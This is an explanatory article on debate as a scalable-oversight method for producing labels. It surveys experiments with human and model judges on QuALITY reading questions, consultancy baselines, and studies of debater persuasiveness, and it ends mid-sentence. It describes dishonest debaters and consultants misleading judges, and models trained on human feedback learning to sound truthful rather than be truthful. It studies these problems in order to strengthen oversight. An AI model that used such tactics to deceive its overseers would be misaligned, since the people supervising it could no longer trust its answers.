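# Using debate to label questions that the human labellers cannot answer

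## How a debate produces a label

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two experts, usually copies of the same language model, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The judge's verdict can serve as a label, meaning the answer, or the mark of correct or incorrect, that someone records for a question to train or test a model later.

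Many methods for shaping a model's behaviour depend on labels from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to get high predicted scores. This works only if the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A labeller who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one will often choose the false one, and nothing later in the process is likely to correct the error. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a model trained on such feedback learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, called scalable oversight, as supplying labels, reward signals or critiques that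 stay reliable even after models reach human level.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories in front of judges who had not read the stories. They wrote that debate could help human judges "generate accurate labels to questions beyond their knowledge". This relies on an assumption from the 2018 proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who misstates the story faces an opponent who has also read it and gains by exposing the misstatement.

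### From question to verdict

One question from the experiments with human judges illustrates the whole procedure. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story. In both candidate answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie. In answer A, she goes with him on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy lunch together. In answer B, they hike in the hills near the college, and Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike. Answer A is correct, but the judge does not know this.

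These candidate answers came from a reading test. For a question that nobody has answered, the obvious source of candidates is a model. In the version of debate that Bowman and colleagues describe, a model proposes one answer and then argues both for and against it.

Each debater now gets a side. Khan and colleagues gave two copies of the same model nearly identical prompts, with a different answer to defend, and told neither copy whether its answer was right. Someone labelling an unanswered question could not tell them, since they do not know which answer is wrong. Telling the debaters would also distort an experiment, because models trained to be honest tend to concede when they learn that they are defending a falsehood. The concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so the measured accuracy overstates how well the method works.

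The debaters then argued for three rounds. In each round, both wrote at the same time, without seeing the other's new argument. They were told to open with a case for their answer, then attack the opponent's case, then answer the attack. Each argument was limited to 150 words, so the judge read at most 900. In the strongest version, each debater drafted 16 arguments per round, and another model, which had not read the story either, picked the one most likely to persuade. Michael and colleagues, who mainly used human debaters, had the two sides open simultaneously and then take turns, while the judge asked questions and decided when to stop.

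In the Teena debate, A's defender quoted the lines in which Eddie calls off the search and suggests eating their sandwiches. B's defender quoted a long explanation by Eddie of how scientists make elements radioactive. In the second round, A's defender pointed out that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, when Teena's mother asks for it. B's defender replied that the timing mattered less than Teena's continuing education. A judge who had heard only B's side would have had little reason to ask where Eddie was when he gave the explanation.

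The judge cannot look anything up, so without quotations a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. Debaters therefore mark their quotations, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees matching quotations in green and the rest in yellow. The program does not check who spoke the words, when they were spoken, or what the debater left out, so the debaters can still argue about these.

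The judge chose A with 85% confidence, explaining that the talk about isotopes seemed to have taken place at dinner. Judges in this experiment split 100% between the two answers in steps of five. They could go no higher than 95% and could not choose 50%, so every debate yielded some verdict. Michael and colleagues went further and scored the judges' probabilities with the formula

log₂(p) − 0.05t

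where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge at 85% scores about −0.23 if right and −2.74 if wrong, before the charge for extra rounds. Under this rule a judge does best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. With a model as judge, the confidence can come from the probability that the model gives to each answer letter. Model judges also tend to favour whichever answer stands in a certain position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every transcript twice, with the order swapped.

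The last step is to decide whether to keep the label. Suppose the people collecting labels keep only verdicts with at least 75% confidence. They would keep Teena's label. Another debate was about why a character named Paul is in Tangier. He is there to find a source of protein (humanoid flesh), but the debater for the wrong answer attributed to him the narrator's line about scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The line does appear in the story, and the debater for the right answer never quoted the passage that would have shown who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, so the threshold removes a false label.

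Coverage is the share of questions that remain after such a cut. Discarding questions helps only to the extent that judges are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a judge is 95% confident in a wrong answer, any threshold below 95% lets the false label into the data. Khan and colleagues scored the verdicts but did not train a model on them.

### Testing on questions with known answers

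To measure how many labels are right, an experimenter has to know the answers already, but debate is meant for questions that the labellers cannot answer. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way round this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written, and the experts then mark the result. In Cotra's example, people without clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. If a method keeps passing such tests, there is some reason to trust it in cases where no expert can mark the result.

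Bowman and colleagues turned the suggestion into an experiment and made it cheaper by replacing the experts with an existing test that has an answer key. Their first trial involved no debate. People answered reading-comprehension questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, under a five-minute limit that was too short for them to read the story. People got 49% right on their own and 77% with the assistant, while the assistant at its best got 67%. The design can therefore detect when an unreliable model gives people useful help.

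Participants in the trial saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible in a real labelling job. Khan and colleagues were stricter. They showed judges correct answers only during training, on easier questions, and chose which judges to keep based on agreement between judges and the quality of their explanations, without consulting the answer key. Sandwiching is still in use, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask a model for software whose workings they cannot check.

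Most of the questions in the early debate experiments came from *QuALITY*, a reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read a whole text of up to 6,000 words and wrote four-option questions about it. Three or five other people then answered each question with unlimited time. Another five had 45 seconds, with the text on screen for the first 40, which is enough to skim or to search for a phrase. Most of these hurried readers got 3,360 of the 6,737 questions wrong, and those questions make up the hard subset. When Pang and colleagues brought in new readers with unlimited time, the majority answer of three readers matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

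The answer key is a majority vote among the question's writer and the unhurried readers, so "ground truth" in these experiments means labels given directly by people who had the full text.

Khan and colleagues narrowed the hard subset further. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to have read. They kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous. They also cut the four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These choices make the scores easier to interpret, but they also remove the ambiguous and badly posed questions that ordinary unlabelled data would surely contain. How well debate would work on those is an open question.

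An experiment must also ensure that the judge cannot answer alone. In the hidden-text setting, which both debate teams used, the debaters can read the story and the judge cannot. The alternative is to give everyone the same information and use a weaker model as the judge. Hiding the text lets experimenters use the best available model as the judge and forces it to rely on the debate. But a future system might outdo its supervisors through reasoning that they cannot follow, and a verified quotation would not settle much in that case. Using a weaker judge comes closer to that situation. Khan and colleagues tried this with Claude 2 judging GPT-4, saw no benefit from debate, and suspected that the judge was too weak to weigh the arguments. Those models are from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about stronger judges.

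### What to compare the labels with

An accuracy figure for debate means little until one knows how well the judge would have done without it. Some questions partly give themselves away. Pang and colleagues found that a model shown only the questions and options, with no text, got 43.3% right where guessing would get 25%. Experimenters therefore measure a naive judge, who sees the question and the candidate answers and has no expert help. At the other end is the expert ceiling, the accuracy of someone with full access to the relevant information. Performance gap recovered, a measure that Khan and colleagues took from 2023 work by Burns and others on weak models supervising strong ones, places debate between the two:

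performance gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − naive accuracy) ÷ (expert ceiling − naive accuracy)

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, naive model judges, who saw neither the debate nor the story, answered 48% of questions correctly, which is about chance. Model judges reached 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the story. Debate therefore closed 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap between naive judges and judges with the story, or about 62%. On a larger set of 400 questions, it closed 60% of the gap.

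The measure is sensitive to the ceiling, which for human judges is partly a guess. Khan and colleagues took their 89% ceiling from Pang and colleagues rather than measuring it, and noted that it was probably too low because their own study used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Their human judges' accuracy went from 60% to 88%, which recovers 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89% and 70% if it is 100%. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards how sound each official answer was, and estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from the replies.

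Even a large recovered gap does not show that the second debater was needed, since a judge might do as well with one expert. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy to test this, and it is now the usual baseline. The judge questions a single expert, who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. If the expert were usually right, the judge could do well by always agreeing. The expert may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge has as much to read as in a debate. Debate beat consultancy in both teams' main experiments. However, Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, and granted that a real model may be right more than half the time. A variant called open consultancy allows for this by letting the expert choose which answer to argue for.

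### Debates that end in a vote

Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure. In the multi-agent debate that Du and colleagues described in 2023, several copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and settle on a common answer, typically the majority's. The copies have no assigned sides and no outside judge, so the label is the answer they reach among themselves. If they share a false belief, they can all agree on it, and nothing prompts any of them to object. In a judged debate, one copy has to object whatever it believes, and a judge who has argued for neither answer decides.

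The two methods also suit different situations. Khan and colleagues tested judged debate on ten benchmarks, using the same model for the debaters and the judge and giving them all the same information. Debate did worse on nine of the benchmarks than the best way of putting the question to a single model. A judge who already knows what the debaters know has little to learn from them. Judged debate can also include voting, with several judges deciding the same question and the majority verdict becoming the label, but the debaters don't vote.

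## The case that debate gives non-experts labels close to expert quality

Supporters of debate hold that people who know nothing about a subject can label questions about it almost as accurately as experts if two experts argue each question in front of them. They argue that this works even when the experts are biased or dishonest, because each has a reason to expose the other. Khan and colleagues concluded that debate can already produce "expert labels for data using only non-experts and untrustworthy experts". The idea began as an argument about a game, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which the judges had not read the story under debate.

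### Why an honest debater should win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats debate as a game. The winner is the agent that the judge thinks gave more true and useful information. Unlike the debaters in most later experiments, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a model trained to debate a copy of itself will keep losing when it makes false statements, and will learn to stop making them. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They also hoped that at any such equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

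"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge can compare the two destinations and prefers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate should therefore end only when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind.

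All the possible arguments and replies form a branching tree, far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through it, so the judge never sees a full list of each place's advantages. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the end of that path is evidence of which side the whole tree supports. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is probably better from the score of one game, without understanding the moves.

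### Counting primes with a weak judge

Irving and colleagues made this more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, formally a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. In this analogy, a labeller who has to write the answers can handle only problems in P, while one who only checks someone else's answers can also handle problems in NP.

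A labeller who also hears objections can go further. Let q be the question and H the judge, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, the answer to the question is yes if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that Alice has some statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Further rounds add more statements and replies to the formula, and the same judge can then settle harder questions. If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle everything in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

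One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are actually 18. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 11 and 7, so if hers add up to 19, at least one must be false. Suppose she says 11 and 8. Bob disputes the 8, and Alice must then split 33 to 64 in the same way. Bob keeps choosing a half where her count is wrong: 49 to 64, then 49 to 56, then 49 to 52, then 51 to 52. After six splits, Alice is left claiming that 51 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by 3.

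The judge has checked six additions and one number. A range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 splits. If Alice gives the right total at the start, Bob has no false half to pick, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never choose a bad move, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later relaxed the assumption about computing power by designing debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. The human judge is harder to fit into the analogy, because a range of numbers can be split into halves that anyone can add up, but a judge may have to weigh all the evidence about a character's motives at once and may get it wrong.

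### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018 models could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues ran a first experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognize a digit from six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a network that saw only four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. These networks then served as judges. Two players who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one right and one wrong, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could pick misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The judge chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

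Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was hard for the honest player because the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. However, the liar had to name the digit before the first pixel. When Irving and colleagues dropped this rule, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels the judge had already seen. Debates between two fixed candidate answers also commit each side to an answer from the start.

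Most of the lies that still succeeded involved the digits 8 and 9. The liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The rules allowed only bright pixels, so the honest player could not point to the gap where the missing stroke should be. Someone who can only quote from a story has a similar difficulty when the truth depends on something the story never mentions.

These gains are relative to a judge shown random pixels. Irving and colleagues did not report how well the judge does when a single player chooses all the pixels, so some of the improvement may come from having a player pick informative pixels rather than from debate.

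Irving and colleagues also tried the idea informally with people, who argued about whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel during the debate. Suppose Alice says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice can answer that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must then invent another explanation that also fits everything around it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they left a formal test to others.

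### People debating people

In 2022 Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns did not help judges answer hard reading questions from QuALITY. Michael and colleagues suspected that the format was responsible, because the judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and so needed the debaters less, and because each debater faced at most one rebuttal. In their own design, they hid the story and let the judge prolong the debate, so any claim might be attacked in a later round.

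The study's 19 participants all worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions: 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts, and 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in the expert role. The judges were always human. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

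Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalised judges for extra rounds. A judge who asks for two more rounds and finishes with 90% on the right answer scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. They set the penalty low enough that a judge at 90% should ask for another round even if it would raise their confidence by only two percentage points. The scores determined a place on a leaderboard and did not affect pay.

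Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04). The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 92.5%, because the debaters thought about 3% of the official answers were wrong and another 10% arguable. Judges began nearly all the debates close to 50%. With 50% as the naive accuracy, debate recovered 80% of the gap to the ceiling and consultancy recovered 56%.

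The difference is not very secure. It barely remained significant (p = 0.049) when Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges. Participants had also been debating for months before the first consultancy in June, and this practice may have improved the debate results.

The judges also look better by accuracy than by score. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would have done better on average by saying 50% at the start. The scoring rule penalises confident mistakes heavily, and debate judges made enough of them to cancel most of what they gained from being right 84% of the time.

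Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters together, and their sessions were longer, yet judges learned less from them. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes a debater's claims more credible. The opponent has every reason to object to a false claim, so the judge can treat the lack of an objection as evidence that the claim is true. With a consultant, the judge can rely on little except the quotations.

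The wrong verdicts fit this explanation. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each group, so each percentage represents roughly a dozen sessions. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to miss less evidence and better consultants to hide more of it, which would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate as experts improve. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

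The sessions with GPT-4 gave a rough test of the prediction, because GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the students. It often repeated itself, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had appeared before. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With human experts, accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than debating skill.

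### Models debating models

Khan and colleagues used only models as experts, which let them vary skill more finely. Their main tool was best-of-N, in which a second model chooses among N drafts. It rates each draft beside a stock reply from the other side ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong"). This procedure doesn't use the answer key, so people could also apply it to questions with no known answers.

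In the main test with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, and the best of 16 drafts was used each time. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after training, and collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. The 60% figure for unaided judges comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Letting some judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy. In earlier trials with other prompts, word limits and selection methods, debate accuracy had stayed between 86% and 92%.

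| Experiment | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | people | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | people | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as expert | people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
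| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as expert | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

On these figures, "close to expert quality" is a fair description of human judges, who finished 8.5 points below the ceiling in one experiment and between 1 and 12 points below it in the other. It fits model judges less well, because they were still about 17 points below the ceiling.

Khan and colleagues also examined all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges and found much the same causes as Michael and colleagues had. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the consultancies that were judged wrongly, the judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant. Khan and colleagues took this to mean that accuracy in debate was limited mainly by the debaters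 and would rise with better ones.

### What happens as experts grow more persuasive

To test this, they needed a measure of persuasiveness, and they took one from chess. An Elo rating expresses a player's skill as a number, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. For debaters with ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

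Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters, built from four language models with different numbers of drafts. Some also revised their arguments after criticism. Opponents argued each question twice, swapping sides, so that neither gained from being assigned the easier answer. The rating of Claude 2.1 with a single draft was set at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, so it should win about 69% of its debates against single-draft Claude 2.1.

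Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then let each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and judges were right more often when the debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, by contrast, choosing from more drafts helped consultants most when they were defending the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate.

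Supporters rely on this finding more than on any single accuracy figure. People who collect labels for unanswered questions cannot check whether their debaters are truthful, but they can see who wins. If the finding holds generally, they can select or train debaters to win, and the labels will improve. Doing the same with a consultant would make the labels worse.

Part of the contrast is a matter of arithmetic, however. Suppose that a consultant wins a share a of its sessions when it has the right answer and a share b when it has the wrong one. Each case makes up half the total, so

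win rate = (a + b) ÷ 2

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2

A consultant that wins 90% of all its sessions must win at least 80% of those in which it is wrong. The judge's accuracy then cannot exceed 60%, and at a win rate of 100% it must be 50%. Khan and colleagues included the data point for a 100% win rate when they fitted a line to their consultancy results. When two copies of a model debate each other, one copy wins each debate however skilled they are, so greater skill does not limit the judge's accuracy in this way.

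In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues first trained a judge that was less inclined to agree, and then trained models to persuade it. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points in debate as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend in consultancy. The rise in debate therefore held up under a stricter test, while the fall that Khan and colleagues found in consultancy may be due in large part to a judge that agreed too easily.

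### How far the trend can be extended

Khan and colleagues describe their result as weak evidence that debate favours the truth when both sides play as well as possible. One reason for caution is that GPT-4-Turbo was both the main judge and the model behind the strongest debaters, so most of the rise in accuracy with debater skill comes from debaters weaker than the judge. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4. Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were the judges, which suggests that the judge need not be as strong as the debaters. But none of these debaters was far more capable than the people or models judging them, whereas a system that knows more than any expert would be.

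The trend is also less regular with human judges. In a smaller trial, they were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models than debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, as the theory predicts. But their accuracy was about the same with both of the weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. The ratings came from model judges, and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

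All of the tournament questions were about fiction. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same trend on other material, including mathematics, logic and science. Stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts when they could read a source text that the judge could not, though the improvement was smaller than in the tournament. When the judge and debaters had the same information, the debaters' ratings were close together and the judge's accuracy changed little. Every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Choosing the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the earlier finding may not extend reliably beyond QuALITY.

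Debate has outperformed consultancy more reliably in studies outside fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The gain of about seven points is useful, but it leaves the judges well short of producing reliable labels. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that people became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

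Debate may also work less well when the judge cannot verify the evidence. Accuracy dropped when Khan and colleagues removed verified quotations. Other fields might have their own means of verification, such as simulators for mathematics or trusted data for physics. But a stronger model may also have learned facts in training that no document or tool can readily confirm, and its opponent would struggle to prove or disprove them to a judge.

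The models had also been through training that encourages honesty, which may make them argue poorly for false answers even if those answers are not especially hard to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, and presents this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Honesty training could also explain this finding. The paper also reports that arguing against their beliefs could lead models to write more elaborate and better arguments, which complicates the result.

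If honesty training explains the advantage, a model willing to deceive might not show it, and there would be no reason to expect accuracy to rise with debating skill. The human debates are some evidence against this. The students arguing for false answers had no such training and were trying to win, yet they lost 84% of the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a better dishonest strategy that their debaters didn't find. Selecting the best of 16 drafts is also not a very thorough search for one.

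Newer experiments give some support to each side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about code and logic puzzles, using a judge that was weaker than the debaters but could see all the information. Adding a critic improved the labels in the three most capable of the five model pairings. They also cite Engels and others (2025), who studied four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but the success rate in every game fell as the system under oversight grew stronger.

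That decline is compatible with the rise that Khan and colleagues found. Their debaters were mostly approaching the judge's level of ability, while in the games the stronger system's lead over its overseer was growing. Labelling questions that no human expert can answer will involve a growing lead like the one in the games, and no one has yet shown the upward trend under those conditions.

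## The case that evidence and one independent check do the work

A rival explanation is that debate can improve labels, but that the back-and-forth in which each side attacks the other's last argument adds little. When the judge cannot see the source text, debate helps by showing the judge the relevant passages. When the judge can see everything, it helps because a second competent model has checked the answer.

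If this is right, people collecting labels could save money by showing the judge only two sets of quotations, or one critique. The accuracy figures would also support the 2018 theory less than they appear to, because that theory relies on debaters refuting each other's lies. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that removed part of a debate and measured the judges' accuracy without it.

### Readers who gained from quotations but not from arguments

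In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge accepted their argument for a right answer and 50 cents each time a judge accepted their argument for a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

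The judges were 194 workers from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story on screen. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw quotations for both answers, and could click on a quotation to find it in the story. In a third they saw the arguments as well. Parrish and colleagues picked wrong answers that had tempted hurried readers, unhurried readers or both, and the results varied slightly with the type of wrong answer.

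| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, but there was no such difference for the arguments. Of the 91 workers who replied, 21 had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

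These arguments did not respond to each other, so rebuttals might have helped. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with quotations. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could abstain, which the scoring made worthwhile below 60% confidence at first and below 75% later.

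| Second verdict | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rule, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% rule, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% rule, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% rule, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Seeing the arguments made no significant difference under either rule. The arguments were reasonably good, since two raters gave a sample of them an average of more than 7 out of 10. But the study had only 16 judges, so it could have missed a small benefit.

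Michael and colleagues blamed the format for these results, and found that debate did help once they had hidden the story, removed the limit on rounds and let judges ask questions. Their explanation gives the rival view considerable support, because once judges could no longer skim the story, debate may have helped mainly by revealing parts of it. The judges' questions were probably not the reason, because Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate with and without them.

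### What judges take from a debate about a hidden text

Khan and colleagues also tested the parts of a debate separately. Accuracy fell when debaters had no verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that it rose when judges saw the quotations without the arguments. Extra rounds did not help model judges. Kenton and colleagues infer that the tool for verifying quotations contributed more than the arguing did, and that the debaters could settle most questions in their opening statements, before either replied.

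A reply can decide a particular case, as a point that A's defender made in the second round did in the debate about Teena. But if average accuracy stays flat as rounds are added, decisive replies like this must be rare, or later rounds must mislead judges about as often as they help.

Even quotations shown without the arguments depend partly on the debate, because two opponents picked them, each looking for lines that favoured one answer. The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran suggest that this selection matters more than the amount of text, since they revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, while the less accurate consultancies revealed 5.8%. The GPT-4 debates, which had no such accuracy advantage over consultancy, contained 127 characters of new quotation per round, against 362 in the human debates. The most defensible version of the evidence view is therefore that judges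 need evidence chosen by both sides.

Michael and colleagues report one finding that favours later rounds. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in 8% the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. They suggest making judges wait for one more reply in both situations. The 25% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of correct verdicts that also came after one round. If judges stopped after one round just as often when they were right, haste would not explain the errors.

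### Two advocates who never answer each other

If debate helps a judge mainly by providing evidence for both sides, two consultants who never see each other's work should help almost as much as two debaters. Arnesen and colleagues tested this on 433 hard questions from QuALITY. The debaters and consultants were small models, 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 that the team had trained to persuade. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

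With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. In what Arnesen and colleagues call ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and a program averages the two results. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in A after hearing A's consultant, and 60% confident in B after hearing B's. Scored separately, one of these verdicts is right and the other wrong. But 60% for B is 40% for A, so the average for A is

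(80% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 60%

and A wins. A judge who agrees too easily with everyone can still reach the right answer, provided that the better case is the more convincing one. Accuracy rose to 72%.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript, and accuracy was 75%. In debate, where each side also reads the other's opening and can respond to it, accuracy was 77%. Accuracy was nine percentage points higher with debate than with a single consultant. Four of those points came with reading both sides, three more with reading them together, and the remaining two with everything else, including the replies.

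Even those two points may have another cause. Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants to persuade a judge unopposed and the debaters to persuade a judge against an opponent, so the debaters may simply have learned to write more useful speeches. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, as after two-round debates.

The experiment cannot show whether replies are useless or whether these models were bad at writing them. In one published transcript, about a family's reasons for space travel, a debater begins a reasonable rebuttal, starts to quote the story, and then repeats the fragment "It's not big, but" dozens of times. A judge would learn little from that reply, and a more capable debater might have written a better one.

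### When the judge can see everything

A judge who already has all the information does not need debaters to quote it. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and with a judge answering alone, on nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for three rounds, picking the most persuasive of four drafts in each round. The judges were the same model and the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

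Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge. They were QuALITY, the yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles in BoolQ, and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing:

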